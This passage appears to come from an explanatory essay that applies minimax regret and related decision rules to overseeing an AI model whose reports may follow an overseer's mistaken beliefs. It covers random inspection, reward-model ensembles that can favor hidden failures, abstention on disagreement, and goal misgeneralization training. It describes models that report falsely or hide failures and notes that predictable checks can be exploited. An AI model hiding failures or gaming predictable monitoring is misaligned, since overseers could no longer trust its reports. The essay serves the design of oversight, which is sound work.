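| Plan | Loss, truth rule | Loss, belief rule | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust every report | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Inspect 62.5% of cases | 0.1875 | 0.4875 | 0.4875 | 0.1875 |
| Inspect every case | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

If the owners had to treat all cases alike, minimax regret would favor inspecting, because its largest regret is 0.3, compared with 0.5 for not inspecting. Manski favors splitting cases between the two options because it limits the damage from both possible mistakes, trusting a bad model and paying to check a good one. Under the belief rule, the owners would still miss 3 of the 8 thefts in every 100 uses if they inspected 62.5% of cases.

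They should choose the cases at random. *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021) notes that randomizing makes decisions less predictable and so harder to exploit. A robber who knew that nobody opened the vault on Mondays would come on a Monday, and the 8% figure would no longer apply to the cases left unchecked.

### How each criterion responds to evidence

In *Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972; first published 1954) rejects the worst-case loss criterion with an example about a ladder that may be defective. A new ladder costs 1. Using the old one brings a gain of 1 if it is sound and an injury equivalent to a loss of 10 if it is not. Someone who wants the smallest worst-case loss will throw the old ladder away, whatever the test results.

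The same thing happens in the vault. Suppose a technician stages a theft to test the model, and the test identifies the correct rule 90% of the time, whichever rule that is. The owners could trust the model if it passes and inspect every case if it fails. Under the truth rule, they would inspect needlessly 10% of the time, for a regret of 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. Under the belief rule, they would trust it wrongly 10% of the time, for a regret of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The test cuts the largest regret from 0.1875 to 0.05. But under the belief rule, the plan's loss is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.35, compared with 0.3 for inspecting everything, so an owner who considered only the worst-case loss would ignore the test and inspect everything.

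*Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2023) proves a general version of this for a policy maker choosing between a new policy and the status quo. When the data leave open which is better, the worst-case criterion selects the status quo whatever the data show. Minimax regret uses the data, but if the identified set is large enough, infinitely many plans minimize the largest regret, and they can lead to different choices on the same evidence. All of these plans sometimes randomize. Montiel Olea and colleagues suggest the one that randomizes least often, since governments may find it hard to assign a policy by lottery.

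Savage thought minimax regret was most acceptable when the largest regret is small compared with what other serious options put at risk. Observations that require few resources often make that regret small, as the technician's test does here. Savage also believed that minimax regret avoids the ladder objection. Parmigiani (1992) disputes this in *Minimax, Information and Ultrapessimism*, with an example in which minimax regret is too pessimistic in Savage's sense but minimizing worst-case loss is not.

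### Using probabilities one only half believes

A more obvious weakness of minimax regret is that it uses no probabilities, so it ignores even good reasons to think one possibility unlikely. Savage illustrated this with an even-money bet that internal combustion engines would be obsolete in American cars by 1970. Almost anyone at the time would have thought it a bad bet, but minimax regret recommends tossing a coin to decide whether to take it.

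The vault's owners have some reasons of this kind. The experiments on weak supervisors and planted errors bear on how likely a model is to copy an overseer's mistakes, but they don't justify a single figure for p. *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2024) studies decision makers who use a set of probability distributions instead of one. If the owners can say only that p is between 0.1 and 0.3, they should trust the reports, because trusting has the lowest expected regret for every p in that range. If the range is 0.1 to 0.5, it includes the threshold of 0.375, and the plan with the smallest worst-case expected regret is again to inspect 62.5% of cases. Better evidence about p therefore changes the decision only if it moves the whole range to one side of the threshold.

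Under this approach, the decision maker's best plan before seeing further data can differ from their best choice afterwards, even though both start from the same set of distributions.

### Training against the largest regret

Developers can also use minimax regret to decide what a model trains on. In Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues' (2025) *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, a simulated mouse learns to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is usually in the top left corner. It could learn to go to the cheese or to the corner, and only mazes with the cheese elsewhere distinguish the two goals.

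Ordinary training maximizes the average score over a fixed mix of mazes. If scores run from 0 to 1 and one maze in 200 separates the goals, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.005 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score could therefore produce this mouse. Under minimax regret, an adversary picks the mazes where the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible score. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary would pick only mazes that separate the goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within 0.01 of the best under this criterion is also within 0.01 of the best possible score on any mix of the available mazes.

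They tested this in three environments, varying the share of separating mazes from none to 10%, with a further run on separating mazes alone.

| Environment | Intended goal | Goal the mouse may learn instead | Share of separating mazes ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | reach the cheese | reach the corner | about 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish | about 1% |
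| Keys and chests | open chests | collect keys | about 10% |

The adversaries kept a stock of mazes with high estimated regret and trained the mouse on them. In the first environment, every version of this method learned the intended goal when 1% of mazes separated the goals. The strongest version also made edited copies of the mazes in its stock and calculated the best possible score exactly. It was robust in all three environments even when only one maze in 100,000 separated the goals.

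Developers will rarely have a program that computes the best possible score. When the same adversary had to estimate that score from the mouse's own past results, it did worse than ordinary training in the keys and chests environment. The mouse rarely scored high there in mazes that separated the goals, so the adversary underestimated how much better the mouse could do. The adversaries also failed when no training maze separated the goals, unless they could create one by editing.

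In an appendix experiment, the adversary minimized the mouse's score instead of maximizing its regret. In the corner environment, it filled most of its stock with mazes where walls blocked the way to the cheese. The mouse scored zero in those mazes whatever it did, so it learned nothing from them, and it performed badly even in ordinary mazes. Maximizing regret avoids this problem because an unsolvable maze has zero regret.

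In the vault example, the hardest requirement to meet is a correct reward in the cases that separate the rules. If the reward comes from the overseer's verdicts, a model has no regret when it wrongly answers "yes" on a C case and high regret when it correctly answers "no". The adversary would then pick C cases where the model was truthful, and training would teach it the false answer. The method can make a few correctly labeled C cases count for much more, but without correct labels it favors the belief rule more strongly than ordinary training does.

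### Ensembles and abstention

Developers who train on an overseer's ratings can apply a worst-case criterion with a *reward-model ensemble*. They train several models to predict the ratings, each from a different random starting point, and score each action by the lowest rating that any of the models predicts.

In the earlier example of a clean log, the overseer's rating fit values of 5 for honest success and −3 for a hidden failure, but it also fit values of 3 and 5, or 2 and 9. If an ensemble contains models with the pairs (5, −3) and (3, 5), the lowest scores are 3 for honest success and −3 for a hidden failure, so training favors honesty. An ensemble with only (3, 5) and (2, 9) has lowest scores of 2 and 5, so training favors hiding. Both of these models make the serious mistake of rating a hidden failure above honest success, although they disagree about how good each outcome is.

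An ensemble can also be used to decide when to *abstain*, or withhold an answer and send the case to a person. If the surviving rules all give the same answer, the system reports it. Otherwise, someone opens the vault. Suppose the owners have one reporter that follows the truth rule and one that follows the belief rule, but don't know which is which. The two disagree on the 10% of uses that are C or D cases. Inspecting the vault only when they disagree costs an average of 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 per use, a tenth of the cost of inspecting it every time, and catches every theft.

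If both reporters follow the belief rule, they never disagree, and the owners lose 0.8 per case. This could easily happen, because the models train on the same labels even when they have different starting points. Abstaining on disagreement still loses less on average than inspecting everything if the chance that both reporters are wrong on C cases is below about 35%. But if the reporters agree on every case, the owners cannot tell whether both are right or both are wrong on C cases. They then face the original decision, and the minimax-regret choice is again to inspect 62.5% of cases.

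Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention related work on agents that detect unfamiliar situations and can ask an expert for help at a penalty. This approach needs no second model, but the agent has to detect that something is unusual. An agent that relies only on the camera's picture can't tell a C case from an A case.

### Does the answer depend on which rules are on the list?

An owner with no idea which rule is true might give each rule on the list the same probability. If the list contains only the truth rule and the belief rule, the belief rule gets 1/2, which is above the threshold of 0.375, so the owner inspects. If the owner adds the "both" rule, the belief rule gets 1/3, which is below the threshold, so the owner trusts. Yet the "both" rule leads to the same losses as the truth rule here, so listing it separately should make no difference.

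The worst-case criteria avoid this problem, since a duplicate changes neither the largest loss nor the largest regret. But Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, proves that any criterion unaffected by duplicates must violate some other plausible condition. The proof uses three options and two possible states, S1 and S2, with S2 split into two duplicates:

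| Option | S1 | First copy of S2 | Second copy of S2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Before the split, option 1 has payoffs of 2 and 1 and option 2 has payoffs of 1 and 2, so someone with no reason to think either state more likely should be indifferent between the two options. If duplicate states don't matter, that person is still indifferent after the split. Options 2 and 3 have the same payoffs in a different order, so the person should also be indifferent between those, and therefore between options 1 and 3. But option 3 is never worse than option 1 and is better in one state.

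Minimax regret escapes the contradiction partly by letting an added option change the choice between the others. Suppose the vault's owners must treat all cases alike, and are given the further option of trusting the reports and also dismissing the guards. This would gain 0.4 per case under the truth rule and lose 2 under the belief rule. Because 0.4 is now the best result under the truth rule, the largest regret of inspecting rises from 0.3 to 0.7. The largest regret of trusting is still 0.5, so the owners switch from inspecting to trusting because of an option they don't take. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, treats such reversals as the behavior that identifies a decision maker who perceives ambiguity, meaning uncertainty without known probabilities. This explains the reversals, but an owner may still find them hard to defend.

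Adding a state that is really different can also change which action is best under a worst-case criterion. Suppose the robbers might have fakes good enough to fool the inspector as well as the camera, and might use them in 10% of cases. Trusting the reports would then give a loss of 1, and inspecting every case a loss of 1.3. Under the worst-case loss criterion, the best choice changes from inspecting everything to inspecting nothing, because inspection is useless in the worst state. Under minimax regret, the best inspection rate is still 62.5%, since the regret from useless inspections is the same as under the truth rule. Puppe and Schlag (2006) partially defend the worst-case loss criterion by showing that its usual axioms allow the decision maker to ignore a state if every action does worse in it than any action does in the others, as is the case here.

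Other additions do change the minimax-regret plan. If C cases make up a share s of uses, the plan is to inspect a share 1 − 0.03/s of cases when s is above 3%, and none otherwise. An owner who thinks s could be as high as 20% should inspect 85% of cases instead of 62.5%. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026) reports a common complaint that the worst case behind such a plan is often implausible, and suggests reconsidering which cases remain possible once the data are in. For the vault, random inspections would provide evidence about s, and the owners could then adjust how often they inspect.

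The best reply to the objection is that the list should not be arbitrary. Manski takes the list from the identified set, so a rule stays on it unless the data or a credible assumption excludes that rule. For example, a well-supported cap on the overseer's error rate would exclude a C share of 20%. An expected-loss calculation also depends on the list, because it gives unlisted rules zero probability. Owners can also recalculate the plan under different assumptions and report how much it changes.

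This does not help with possibilities that nobody has thought of, and Manski accepts that decision theory does not address them. But random inspections offer some protection. If the model follows a rule that nobody listed and misses an unforeseen kind of theft, an inspector who opens the vault in 62.5% of cases will catch about that share of the thefts, as long as the inspector can recognize them.
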